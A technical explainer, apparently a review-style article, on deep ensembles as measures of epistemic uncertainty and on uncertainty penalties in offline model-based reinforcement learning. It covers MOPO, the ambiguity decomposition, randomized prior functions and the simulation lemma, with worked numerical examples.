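# Ensembles of neural networks as a measure of uncertainty, and their use for conservative decisions in reinforcement learning

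## Ensembles, learned environment models and learning from fixed data

An ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that learn the same task separately. The members give nearly the same answer where training data are plentiful, but their answers often differ where data are scarce. Many researchers therefore treat the members' disagreement, the spread of their predictions for one input, as a measure of how far to trust the networks on that input.

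A measure of uncertainty is particularly useful in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards what to do. Some methods train a network to imitate the environment and then let the program practise in the imitation, where practice takes few resources and causes no damage. But the imitation is always wrong somewhere, and a search for high reward tends to find the places where its errors make the predicted reward too high, because the search can't distinguish these errors from good plans. A program that can still act in the real environment soon encounters the mistake and collects data that correct it, but a program limited to a fixed set of recordings can't collect new data.

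### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each step, the environment is in a state s, the program takes an action a, and the environment returns a numerical reward r and the next state s′. For a walking robot, the state might include the joint angles and speeds, the action might be the motor torques, and the reward might be the distance covered. A policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. The program adjusts its policy to increase the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1.

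The value function Q(s,a) estimates the return that follows from taking action a in state s and keeping to the policy afterwards. Many algorithms learn it by repeating the Bellman update, which replaces the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s,a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a corridor of three cells and an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the update first gives the value 1 to stepping down from the bottom cell. On the next pass the middle cell gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and on the pass after that the top cell gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each pass therefore extends the effect of the reward one cell further back. With γ = 0, only the bottom cell would have a nonzero value.

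An environment model is a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. A rollout is a sequence of steps simulated inside it. Suppose the corridor data never include a step up from the top cell, and the environment model wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for it. The Bellman update then assigns a value of 1 to stepping up and 0.81 to stepping down, so the policy walks out of the top exit and earns nothing, whereas training that included one real attempt at this step would expose the model's error.

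### Learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further trials in the environment. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives driving and health care as examples of fields where trial and error is impractical but large recordings exist. The simplest approach is to copy the recorded actions, which works if an expert produced them. But recorded behaviour is often mediocre, and the task at hand may differ from the one in the recordings. Yu and colleagues therefore wanted to go further than copying, which requires judging actions that nobody took.

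Yu and colleagues built on a procedure in which the program uses an environment model to simulate short rollouts from states in the dataset. It adds the simulated steps to the recorded ones and improves the policy using both. Each simulated step can take the rollout further from anything in the data.

Researchers call the resulting failure "model exploitation". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces talk of "exploiting" a model's uncertain regions back to the 1990s, and the phrase "model exploitation" to work from 2018 and 2019. The problem persists with larger models, and the survey *World Models* (2026) still lists it as a central concern. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) say it occurs where data coverage is thin. To correct it, they have people compare simulated rollouts and retrain the environment model on those judgements, using epistemic uncertainty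 (defined below) to decide where to retrain.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls an environment model exploitable if some policy earns more reward than another under the model but less in reality. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such a pair of policies exists for essentially every imperfect model, however accurate, provided the candidate policies include all small variations on at least one policy. The exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as reality does, and degenerate cases in which all policies earn the same reward. Restricting the candidates to near-optimal policies does not prevent exploitability.

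On its own this is a fairly weak complaint, since the two policies in the pair might differ by a hair. So the paper also bounds the size of the reversal. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let d be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities (measured as total variation distance), and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. Solved for the margin, the bound states that model and reality can never rank two policies in opposite orders, each by more than

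h(h − 1) / (h − 1 + 1/d)

If the error is one per cent (d = 0.01) and γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 and the margin is about 0.83, out of a possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 and the margin is about 50, out of a possible 100. An error that hardly matters over ten steps can therefore ruin a plan over a hundred, and because the bound is tight, some cases are that bad.

Real cases may be much milder. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright, and found small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to its method planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which fits the bound. However, this is only one task, and the method does not have to learn from a fixed dataset.

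Experiments in offline reinforcement learning mostly report a D4RL score, named after a public collection of datasets and tasks. The score sets a random policy at 0 and an expert one at 100:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

If a random policy collects 20 and an expert 220, a policy that collects 170 scores 75. Scores below 0 and above 100 are possible.

### How to build a deep ensemble

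Long before deep learning, committee machines pooled the predictions of separately trained experts. Bagging trained each member on its own random resample of the data so that the members would differ.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained every ensemble member on the whole dataset instead of on a resample. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct data points, and neural networks usually do better with more data. Bagging made results worse in the paper's experiments. They used the same architecture for all members and varied only the random starting weights and the order of the data, which proved sufficient. They recommended five members as a default.

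An ordinary network for predicting a number outputs just that number. In a deep ensemble each member outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², so that it predicts how much the outcome will scatter as well as where it will fall. Training minimises, over the observed outcomes y,

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The right-hand term penalizes prediction errors, but less so when the predicted variance is large. The left-hand term penalizes large variance, so a member cannot reduce its loss just by predicting high noise everywhere. The loss is lowest when σ² matches the typical squared error.

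Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem with 20 points from a noisy cubic curve. The common approach at the time was to train several ordinary networks and use only the variance of their predictions to measure uncertainty. Training each network to predict a variance as well gave better uncertainty estimates, and combining networks helped most far from the training points. The researchers also suggested an optional step, training on slightly perturbed inputs to smooth the predictions.

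Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for this purpose. However, they report that the advantage over other methods narrows once the individual members are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. They also find that gains flatten beyond about five members. Five members take five times the computation and memory of one, which is manageable for the small networks common in control tasks but a serious burden for a large model.

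### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome itself is random, like the roll of a die (aleatoric uncertainty), or because the model has too little data (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. When a policy learns inside an environment model, high epistemic uncertainty is the sign that the model may be wrong, since a model can predict the probabilities of a random outcome correctly even when aleatoric uncertainty is high.

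A deep ensemble gives a number for each. If M members predict means μ₁ to μ_M and variances σ₁² to σ_M², and μ̄ is the average of the means, then the variance of the combined prediction splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ̄)²

The average predicted noise stands for aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of the means for epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose three members predict a robot's next position as 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 metres, each with a variance of 0.04. The average of the means is 1.3. The members differ from it by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the squares of these differences (0.09, 0.01 and 0.16) average about 0.087. The total variance is 0.04 + 0.087, or about 0.127, and more than two thirds of it comes from disagreement between the members. If the members are then trained on much more data from this region and predict 1.28, 1.30 and 1.32, the variance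 of their means drops to about 0.0003. The predicted noise variance stays at 0.04 because the robot's wheels still slip as much as before.

Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. For example, if the robot's wheels slip on wet floors, the slipping is noise when the robot has no moisture sensor, but the networks can learn it once a sensor is fitted.

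### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Given a measure of uncertainty, the obvious way to make a policy cautious is to charge for it. In MOPO, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced, the policy trains on a penalised reward in place of the predicted one:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

Here u(s,a) is the environment model's uncertainty about that state and action, and the weight λ sets how much this uncertainty lowers the reward. The product λu(s,a) is the uncertainty penalty. In practice, u usually comes from an ensemble and is computed from the spread of the members' means, the noise they predict, or both. Yu and colleagues justify subtracting the penalty by proving that the penalised return never exceeds the true return, as long as u is at least as large as the model's real error.

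In the corridor, the model falsely predicted a reward of 1 for stepping up from the top cell, while the familiar route down was worth 0.81. Let u be 0.5 for the untried step and 0 for the familiar ones. With λ = 0.2, the untried step is worth 0.9 and the policy still takes it. With λ = 1, it is worth 0.5 and the policy goes down. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the error, but an agent learning from fixed data doesn't know how large the error is. Too large a penalty can also do harm, because if the step up really had led to a reward of 1, the policy would have given up a better route.

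MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year as MOPO, instead ends the rollout with a low reward as soon as the uncertainty crosses a threshold. Yu and colleagues suggest that MOPO's gradual penalty may have an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Murphy also describes methods that train an ensemble of value functions without an environment model. They choose actions whose average value remains high after subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the members.

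### Differential privacy

Offline learning often uses recordings of people, and a trained policy can leak information about them. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the result. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals in a dataset, and reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use it. Suppose a hospital trains a dosing policy on its patients' records, once with a certain patient's record and once without it. Training involves chance, so each case has a range of possible results. The training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of results, the probability that the result falls in that set in one case is at most e^ε times the probability in the other, plus δ. Suppose also that a test of the finished policy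 would wrongly flag the patient as part of the data one time in a hundred if her record were absent. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the test can flag her at most 2.7 times in a hundred if her record is present, so a flag is poor evidence that she was treated there. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 1.1 in a hundred. With ε = 5 the factor is 148, and the guarantee allows a test that is almost always right about her. A patient's record may also be a whole course of treatment decisions. Trajectory-level privacy protects the entire recorded episode as one unit, which private training methods achieve by clipping each episode's influence on the networks and adding privacy noise.

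## Theory: what disagreement between members measures

An uncertainty penalty protects a policy only if the ensemble members disagree where the environment model is wrong. Whether they do depends on what makes them differ.

### What members share and where they differ

The members of a deep ensemble differ in their random starting weights and data order, and bagging also trains each member on a resampled version of the data. The members usually share everything else, including the architecture, the dataset and the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Some researchers also vary the architecture, as with the detectors compared in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026).

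Disagreement between members does not reveal errors that come from something they share. If a robot's position sensor reads ten centimetres too far in every recording, every member learns the same offset and they all agree on the wrong position. *JUCAL* (2026) notes in a footnote that networks trained on the same dataset are not statistically independent when the dataset itself is treated as random. Agreement among five members is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experiments.

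*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes between uncertainty due to the particular dataset collected and uncertainty due to randomness in training. A deep ensemble captures only the uncertainty due to randomness in training. Measuring the effect of the data would require collecting a new dataset for each member, or imitating this by resampling.

Members can also become alike during training. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that make predictions about connected items, such as sensors along a road. Despite different random starts, the members converged to nearly the same function. They still agreed when the test inputs moved away from the training data and the errors grew, and using an ensemble improved the log-likelihood score on those inputs by less than 3 per cent. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural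 CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that the calculation of disagreement does not compare a new input with the training data. Each case therefore needs an experiment to check whether the members respond differently from one another to unfamiliar inputs.

The three members of an environment model in *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) share even more, because they all use the same frozen encoder, the part of the network that turns raw input into features. If the encoder gives two different situations the same features, the difference between those situations can't make the members' predictions disagree. The paper cautions that environment models with learned encoders may behave differently.

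### A two-weight illustration

A model small enough to solve by hand shows what the random start contributes. (This is an illustration and not an experiment.) Each member predicts

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and all the training inputs lie along the first axis, where x₂ = 0. The true value of w₁ is 1. Training moves w₁ until it equals 1, but it never moves w₂, because every training example multiplies w₂ by zero. Each member therefore ends with the weights (1, its random start).

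Suppose three members start with w₂ at −1, 0 and 1. At the input (1,0) they all predict 1. At (1,1) they predict 0, 1 and 2, which is a variance of 2/3. So far, the members disagree exactly where the data don't determine the answer, which is what a cautious policy needs.

However, the size of the disagreement is unrelated to the size of the error. If the true w₂ is 0, the right answer at (1,1) is 1 and the ensemble's average is correct. If the true w₂ is 10, the right answer is 11 and the average is off by 10. The variance is 2/3 in both cases, because it measures the lack of a constraint on w₂, and no training example depends on w₂.

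The members also agree at (5,0), where they all predict 5, even if no training input went beyond x₁ = 2. That is fine if the true relationship is a straight line, but if it curves, the members are all wrong together because they all assume a straight line.

Disagreement also depends on training settings. Weight decay, a common setting, pulls every weight towards zero. Here it would bring w₂ to zero in all three members, so they would agree everywhere without having seen any new data.

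*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) derives both effects in general. When the training objective determines a unique solution, as it does here with weight decay, disagreement falls below the true epistemic uncertainty. When it doesn't, disagreement only reflects how the random initial weights affect the prediction. In the illustration, if the initial weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the predictions is α²x₂² on average. If the prior for w₂ has mean zero and standard deviation τ, the variance should be τ²x₂², so the ensemble's variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)². With α = 0.1 and τ = 10, it is ten thousand times too small. Engineers normally choose α to make training run smoothly, without considering what w₂ might be.

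In reinforcement learning, an uncertainty estimate that is wrong by a constant factor matters less, because the penalty weight λ rescales the estimate anyway. But where the members agree exactly, their disagreement is zero, so the penalty is zero for any λ.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between disagreement and error. If y is the right answer, μₘ the prediction of member m and μ̄ the average prediction, then

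(y − μ̄)² = average of (y − μₘ)² − average of (μₘ − μ̄)²

The squared error of the ensemble is the average squared error of its members minus their spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. To prove this, write each member's error as the ensemble's error plus the member's difference from the average prediction. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero over the members because their differences from the average sum to zero.

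In the illustration, if the true w₂ is 0, the members' squared errors at (1,1) are 1, 0 and 1. Their average is 2/3, which equals the spread, so the ensemble's error is 0. If the true w₂ is 10, the squared errors are 121, 100 and 81, which average about 100.67. The spread is still 2/3, and subtracting it leaves 100, the square of the ensemble's error of 10.

One can compute the spread without knowing the right answer, for any input, including actions that nobody has tried. Since the left-hand side can't be negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as the spread, so a large spread means a large average error. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that a small spread doesn't show that the error is small, and that members with a strong common bias will agree even outside the training set.

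The decomposition shows that disagreement is never larger than the members' average error, but a conservative decision requires a bound in the opposite direction. The guarantee that Yu and colleagues proved for MOPO holds when the uncertainty estimate is never smaller than the model's error.

Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose what data to collect, a task that suits it better. They trained five networks to approximate a square wave, adding one training example at a time. Choosing the input with the largest disagreement from 800 random candidates gave clearly lower error than choosing an input at random. This method only needs large disagreement to indicate a useful example. If the members agree on a wrong answer, the method misses a useful example, but a policy that relies on that agreement may choose a harmful action.

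A similar relation holds for classification. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting El Niño, measures disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, summed over the classes. This equals the ensemble's improvement over its members' average Brier score, which is the squared error of predicted probabilities. Other researchers measure disagreement with entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* splits the entropy of the average prediction into the members' average entropy and a remainder due to disagreement. If two members both give a class 50 per cent, the remainder is zero. If one gives it 0 per cent and the other 100, the average prediction is the same, but all of its entropy comes from disagreement.

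### When members resemble posterior samples

Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. If each ensemble member were a random draw from the posterior, the spread of their predictions would estimate how uncertain one should be, given the prior and the data. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, nobody can compute the exact posterior except for the simplest networks, and approximations that take little compute often differ from it substantially.

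In the two-weight illustration, the Bayesian reading works if the random starts follow the prior, because the data don't affect w₂ in either the ensemble or the posterior. It fails once the data are noisy. Suppose there are nine training examples, all at (1,0), and each target contains noise with a variance of 1. Ordinary training brings w₁ in every member to the average of the nine targets, so the members agree perfectly at (1,0). But that average still contains some noise. With a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance of w₁ is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, while its variance across the ensemble is zero.

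Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repaired this for linear models. Each member gets its own copy of the targets with fresh noise added, and its own set of weights θ̃ drawn from the prior. It then minimises

sum of (noisy target − prediction)² + (σ²/v) · (distance between its weights and θ̃)²

where σ² is the variance of the noise and v the variance of the prior. They proved that each member is then an exact posterior sample, provided the model is linear and both noise and prior are Gaussian. In the example, w₁ becomes the sum of nine noisy targets and one prior draw, divided by 10. For a given dataset, the fresh noise and the prior draw have a combined variance of 10, and dividing by 10² gives 0.1, as it should.

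The same result follows if each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one, and the sum is trained to fit the data. The trainable network learns to compensate for the fixed one where there are data. Elsewhere the fixed network still affects the prediction, so the members differ. These fixed networks are the randomised prior functions of the title. With real neural networks the members are no longer exact posterior samples, and Osband and colleagues present the linear proof only as a check that the method is sensible.

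"Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning" shows why resampling the data is not enough. If every recorded reward is zero, every resample contains only zeros, and the members may all predict zero even for states that nobody has visited. The paper tests this on an N-by-N grid where the program falls one row per step. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the program reaches the reward only if it moves right every time. A program that explores at random needs on the order of 2^N episodes to learn this. All the resampled ensembles, with 20 members each, did much better than random exploration, but only the one that added a fixed random function to each member kept solving the task as N grew towards 60. Pulling each member's weights towards a random draw is equivalent to adding these functions when the model is linear, but it did not scale in this way.

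These experiments used disagreement to seek out unfamiliar states, so the spread only had to be large enough to send the agent there. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to rely on the spread to judge how wrong its estimates for those states might be, because it can't collect new data to check them.

*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* doesn't treat independently trained networks of different architectures as posterior samples or claim that their disagreement is a calibrated probability of error.

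### Very wide networks

The linear results are more relevant than they might seem, because very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked from an earlier result on such networks. After training, each member equals its random starting function plus a correction that makes it pass through the training points:

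f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y)

Here f₀ is the starting function, X and Y are the training inputs and targets, and Θ is the neural tangent kernel. Θ(x,X) measures how much a training step at the points X also changes the prediction at x. In the two-weight model with one training point at (1,0), the formula gives x₁ + w₂x₂, as before, where w₂ is the random initial value of the second weight.

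These trained functions are not posterior samples, even with unlimited width. To be posterior samples, the starting functions would have to vary according to Θ, the same kernel that governs training. In a standard network, training changes the weights in all layers, but the variation between starting functions matches only the last layer's share of Θ, so they vary too little. Training only the last layer would fix this mismatch, but then the earlier layers would never learn useful features.

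He and colleagues instead add to each member a random function that training can't change, which supplies the missing variation. In the limit of infinite width, each member is then an exact sample from the posterior. The average prediction stays the same, and they proved that the spread is never smaller than that of an ordinary ensemble, so ordinary ensembles are overconfident compared with the exact posterior.

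Their experiments with real networks gave mixed results. They trained ensembles on the first 700,000 flights in a dataset from 2008 and used them to predict delays later in the year. The modified ensembles were slightly worse than unmodified ones when the later data resembled the training data, but got worse more slowly as the data changed. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits also received images of letters. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 60 per cent, the modified ensembles' error rate was more than 15 per cent lower. On colour photographs there was no clear difference. The theory also assumes that the network's features barely change during training, which is a poor description of many networks in use.

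### Disagreement as the effect of a larger network

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) question the Bayesian reading altogether. A network is overparameterised if it has enough weights to fit its training data exactly, as modern networks usually do. They analysed simplified overparameterised networks in which the hidden weights stay at their random initial values and training changes only the output weights. Under mild assumptions, they proved that the average of infinitely many such networks makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide network.

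A member's distance from the ensemble average is therefore its distance from the infinitely wide network. The spread is the average square of that distance, so it measures how much the prediction would change if the network were wider. This may differ from how much the prediction would change with more data.

For one special case, Dern and colleagues could connect this with Bayesian uncertainty. If the hidden features are Gaussian, the spread at an input x is

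spread(x) = r²(x) · S / (D − N − 1)

where D is the number of features, N is the number of data points and S is a constant that depends on the fitted function. The term r²(x) is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for fitting curves that researchers often use as a reference. The pattern over inputs is therefore correct, but the size depends on the width of the network. With six data points, going from 200 to 400 features changes the divisor from 193 to 393 and roughly halves the spread, although nobody has collected any more data.

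With other features, even the pattern can be wrong. When Dern and colleagues used ReLU features, which are common in real networks, the spread and the Gaussian-process uncertainty differed considerably from one input to the next. A wrong pattern is worse for a cautious policy than a wrong scale, because changing λ multiplies every penalty by the same factor and can't correct a penalty that is too small in one state and too large in another. *NOMU* (Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2022) reports faults of this kind in experiments with scarce, noise-free data, where deep ensembles sometimes gave uncertainty bounds that were unreasonably narrow far from the data or unreasonably wide at the training points.

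Ensemble members still disagree at infinite width in the analysis by He and colleagues, but their disagreement vanishes in the one by Dern and colleagues. The results differ because Dern and colleagues start the output weights at zero, so all the variation comes from the random hidden layer and averages out as the layer widens. Real networks usually start with random weights in both the hidden and output layers, so both probably contribute to the disagreement between members.

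Disagreement is still useful. If a somewhat larger network would predict something quite different for a state, that is a good reason for a policy to avoid the state. But small and large networks can also make the same mistake, and disagreement does not detect it.

### Ensembles trained for distribution shift

Several recent proposals try to find a better source of disagreement than starting each member from different random weights. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between members with different random starts mainly reflects the training procedure. They instead train each member for a different degree of distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the network is later used on.

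In each batch of training examples, each member learns only from a set fraction of the examples, those on which its error is currently highest. These hard examples may belong to groups that are rare in the training data and could be more common later. With five members, the fractions are 50, 62.5, 75, 87.5 and 100 per cent. In a batch of 128 examples, the most pessimistic member therefore learns from the 64 with the highest error, while the last member learns from all 128, as in ordinary training.

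The method, called CreDRO, then forms a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that all count as plausible. The set contains every distribution in which each class's probability lies between the lowest and highest that any member gives. CreDRO measures uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. For example, if three members of a two-class ensemble give a class probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, that class's probability ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 in the set. The entropy is 0.97 bits at 0.6 and 0.47 bits at 0.9, so the uncertainty is 0.50 bits.

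No one can observe the true epistemic uncertainty, so Wang and colleagues tested whether their measure separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained 20 members on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of objects, and took the unfamiliar images from other collections. The score is the percentage chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one.

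| Method | What it changes | CIFAR-100 images | Places365 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep ensemble | Nothing | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| Credal wrapper | Only the uncertainty measure | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| CreDRO | Training and the uncertainty measure | 92.5 | 92.7 |

The credal wrapper, an earlier method, computes a credal set from an ordinary ensemble, whose members differ only through randomness in training. It accounts for more than half of the improvement in both columns, so much of the gain comes from summarizing the same disagreement better.

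Another result casts doubt on the proposed explanation. When Wang and colleagues raised the smallest fraction from 50 to 90 per cent, so that all five members trained almost normally, the scores barely changed. They interpret this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the assumed shift contributes little, or that a small shift is enough. However, selecting hard examples worked better than selecting random ones in a test with deliberately mislabelled training data, so the choice of examples has some effect. CreDRO also did best at flagging doubtful tissue images from hospitals whose scanners were not in the training data, a realistic case of distribution shift.

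In the two-weight model, this answers the objection only partly. Suppose the true output is x₁², and the training inputs are (1,0) and (2,0), with targets 1 and 4. Ordinary members all learn w₁ = 1.8 and predict 9 at (5,0), where the right answer is 25. A member that reduces only the larger of its two errors learns w₁ = 1.67 and predicts 8.3. Adding it to the ensemble creates disagreement where ordinary members would show none, but the predictions differ by only about 0.7, compared with an error of 16. At (1,1) nothing improves, because both training examples have x₂ = 0 and reweighting them provides no information about w₂. Training for distribution shift can reveal that the model can't fit all the recorded data at once, but it can't supply missing data. The same limit applies in offline reinforcement learning to actions that nobody took.

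*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) uses a single network instead of an ensemble. The network is trained to assign belief to sets of classes as well as to individual classes, so it can assign belief to "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two. The width of the resulting credal set measures epistemic uncertainty. The thesis reports that this method detects unfamiliar images better than traditional methods do.

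Both methods are for classification, whereas an environment model for a robot predicts continuous quantities such as positions and speeds. Wang and colleagues sketch how their method might extend to continuous quantities, but leave the theory and experiments to future work.

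## Theory: why subtracting uncertainty from the reward limits model error

MOPO guarantees that the penalised return never exceeds the true return if u is large enough. This guarantee depends on how errors in single steps add up to an error in the return, which is where Yu and colleagues begin their proof.

### The telescoping lemma

For any policy, let W(j) be the expected return when the first j steps run in the environment model and all later steps run in the real environment. Then W(0) is the true return, and W(j) approaches the model's predicted return as j goes to infinity. The predicted return minus the true return is therefore the sum of W(j+1) − W(j) over all j ≥ 0.

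Each change comes from a single step. Both mixtures spend the first j steps in the model, and both continue in reality after the step that follows. They differ only in whether the model or reality supplies the next state in that one step. The change is therefore γ^(j+1) times the average of

G(s,a) = average of V(s′) under the model − average of V(s′) in reality

where V(s′) is the return that the policy would really earn from s′ onwards. Adding up the changes gives the telescoping lemma:

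predicted return − true return = γ · average discounted sum of G(s,a) along a rollout

Suppose an action leads either to a state worth 10 or to a state worth 0. The model predicts a 90 per cent chance of reaching the state worth 10, but the real chance is 70 per cent, so G is 9 − 7 = 2. If a policy takes this action once, at the start, and the model is right about everything else, then with γ = 0.9 the predicted return is too high by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

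The rollouts in the lemma take place inside the model, so a program can generate them without any real trials. It can't compute G, however, because V depends on the real environment. Yu and colleagues therefore replace G with an upper bound. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, then V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). Let D(s,a) be the total variation distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones, which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Misplacing that share can change the average value by at most D times the range of V, so

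|G(s,a)| ≤ D(s,a) · r_max / (1 − γ)

In the example, the model misplaces 20 per cent of the probability and the values span a range of 10, which gives exactly 2.

### The simulation lemma

If D is at most d for every state and action, the telescoping lemma gives a bound for all policies at once. The discounted weights of the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so with rewards between 0 and 1

|predicted return − true return| ≤ γd / (1 − γ)²

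This bound is the simulation lemma for a model with a correct reward function. The course notes *Approximate Planning* derive the lemma from the same identity. If the predicted rewards are wrong by up to e, the bound grows by e/(1 − γ). The error grows with the square of the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), because a longer horizon contains more wrong steps and each one affects more of the future reward.

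With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01 the bound is 99, when no return can exceed 100. With d = 0.02 it is 198, which is no limit at all. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh 1 per cent of the probability at every step, so that after 200 steps it has misplaced 200 per cent. In fact the model can only misplace what is still in the right place. After 200 steps at least 0.99^200, or 13 per cent, of the predicted distribution still matches the real one. Counting in this way, they proved the bound

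1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d))

which is 49.7 for d = 0.01 and 66.4 for d = 0.02. With a correct reward function, it equals the margin given earlier for how far a model and reality can rank two policies in opposite orders.

Nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives 0 for ever. The model and reality differ only in whether there is a 1 per cent chance per step of moving from the first state to the second. For example, if a walking robot really has this chance of falling over but the model predicts that it never falls, the predicted return is 100 and the actual return is about 50.

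A policy that is optimal in an inaccurate model can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the first policy's return and underestimate the best policy's return.

In offline learning the main difficulty is d, the largest model error anywhere, because the model may be completely wrong about actions that nobody took. With d = 1, the bound is 99 out of 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma, with one term for the model's bias and one for how far the policy departs from the policy that collected the data. The second term is a reason to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Moving further from it, as MOPO is meant to, requires a separate error estimate for each state-action pair.

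### The lower bound and the guarantee

Suppose a function u(s,a) is at least as large as D(s,a) for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such a function an admissible error estimator. Set

λ = γ · r_max / (1 − γ)

The telescoping lemma says that the true return is the predicted return minus γG, summed along the rollout. Since γ|G| is at most λD, and λD is at most λu, subtracting λu at each step removes at least as much as the model's error could have added:

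true return ≥ average discounted sum of (r(s,a) − λu(s,a)) along a rollout

The right-hand side is the penalised return. A program can compute it entirely inside the model and maximise it with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

A lower bound alone is not enough, because a policy could have a high lower bound and still be much worse than another policy. Let E(π) be the average discounted sum of u along the rollouts of a policy π. For the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return, and for any other policy π,

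true return of π̂ ≥ true return of π − 2λE(π)

The proof has three steps. First, the true return of π̂ is at least its penalised return. Second, the penalised return of π̂ is at least that of π, because π̂ maximises penalised return. Third, the penalised return of π is at most 2λE(π) below its true return, because the penalty subtracts λE(π) and the model may underestimate the return of π by up to another λE(π).

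If π is the policy that made the recordings, the model should be accurate where π goes, so E(π) should be small and π̂ should do about as well as π or better. If π is the best possible policy, how much worse π̂ can do depends on how uncertain the model is along π's rollouts. Uncertainty about actions that π avoids doesn't affect the guarantee.

### What λ does to a single choice

For example, an agent might choose once between two actions, after which the episode ends. The familiar action has a reward of 1 and u = 0, so its penalised reward is 1 for any λ. The unfamiliar action has a predicted reward of 1.5 and u = 0.3.

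| λ | Penalised reward of the unfamiliar action | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | Unfamiliar |
| 1 | 1.2 | Unfamiliar |
| 2 | 0.9 | Familiar |
| 5 | 0.0 | Familiar |
| 99 | −28.2 | Familiar |

The choice changes at λ = 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. The policy accepts one unit of uncertainty only for more than λ in extra predicted reward. If the ensemble's uncertainty were half as large, 0.15, the choice would change at about 3.33.

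Whether caution helps depends on the unfamiliar action's real reward. With λ = 2, the agent earns 0.8 more than it would without the penalty if that reward is 0.2, but 0.4 less if it is 1.4.

### The size of λ in theory and in practice

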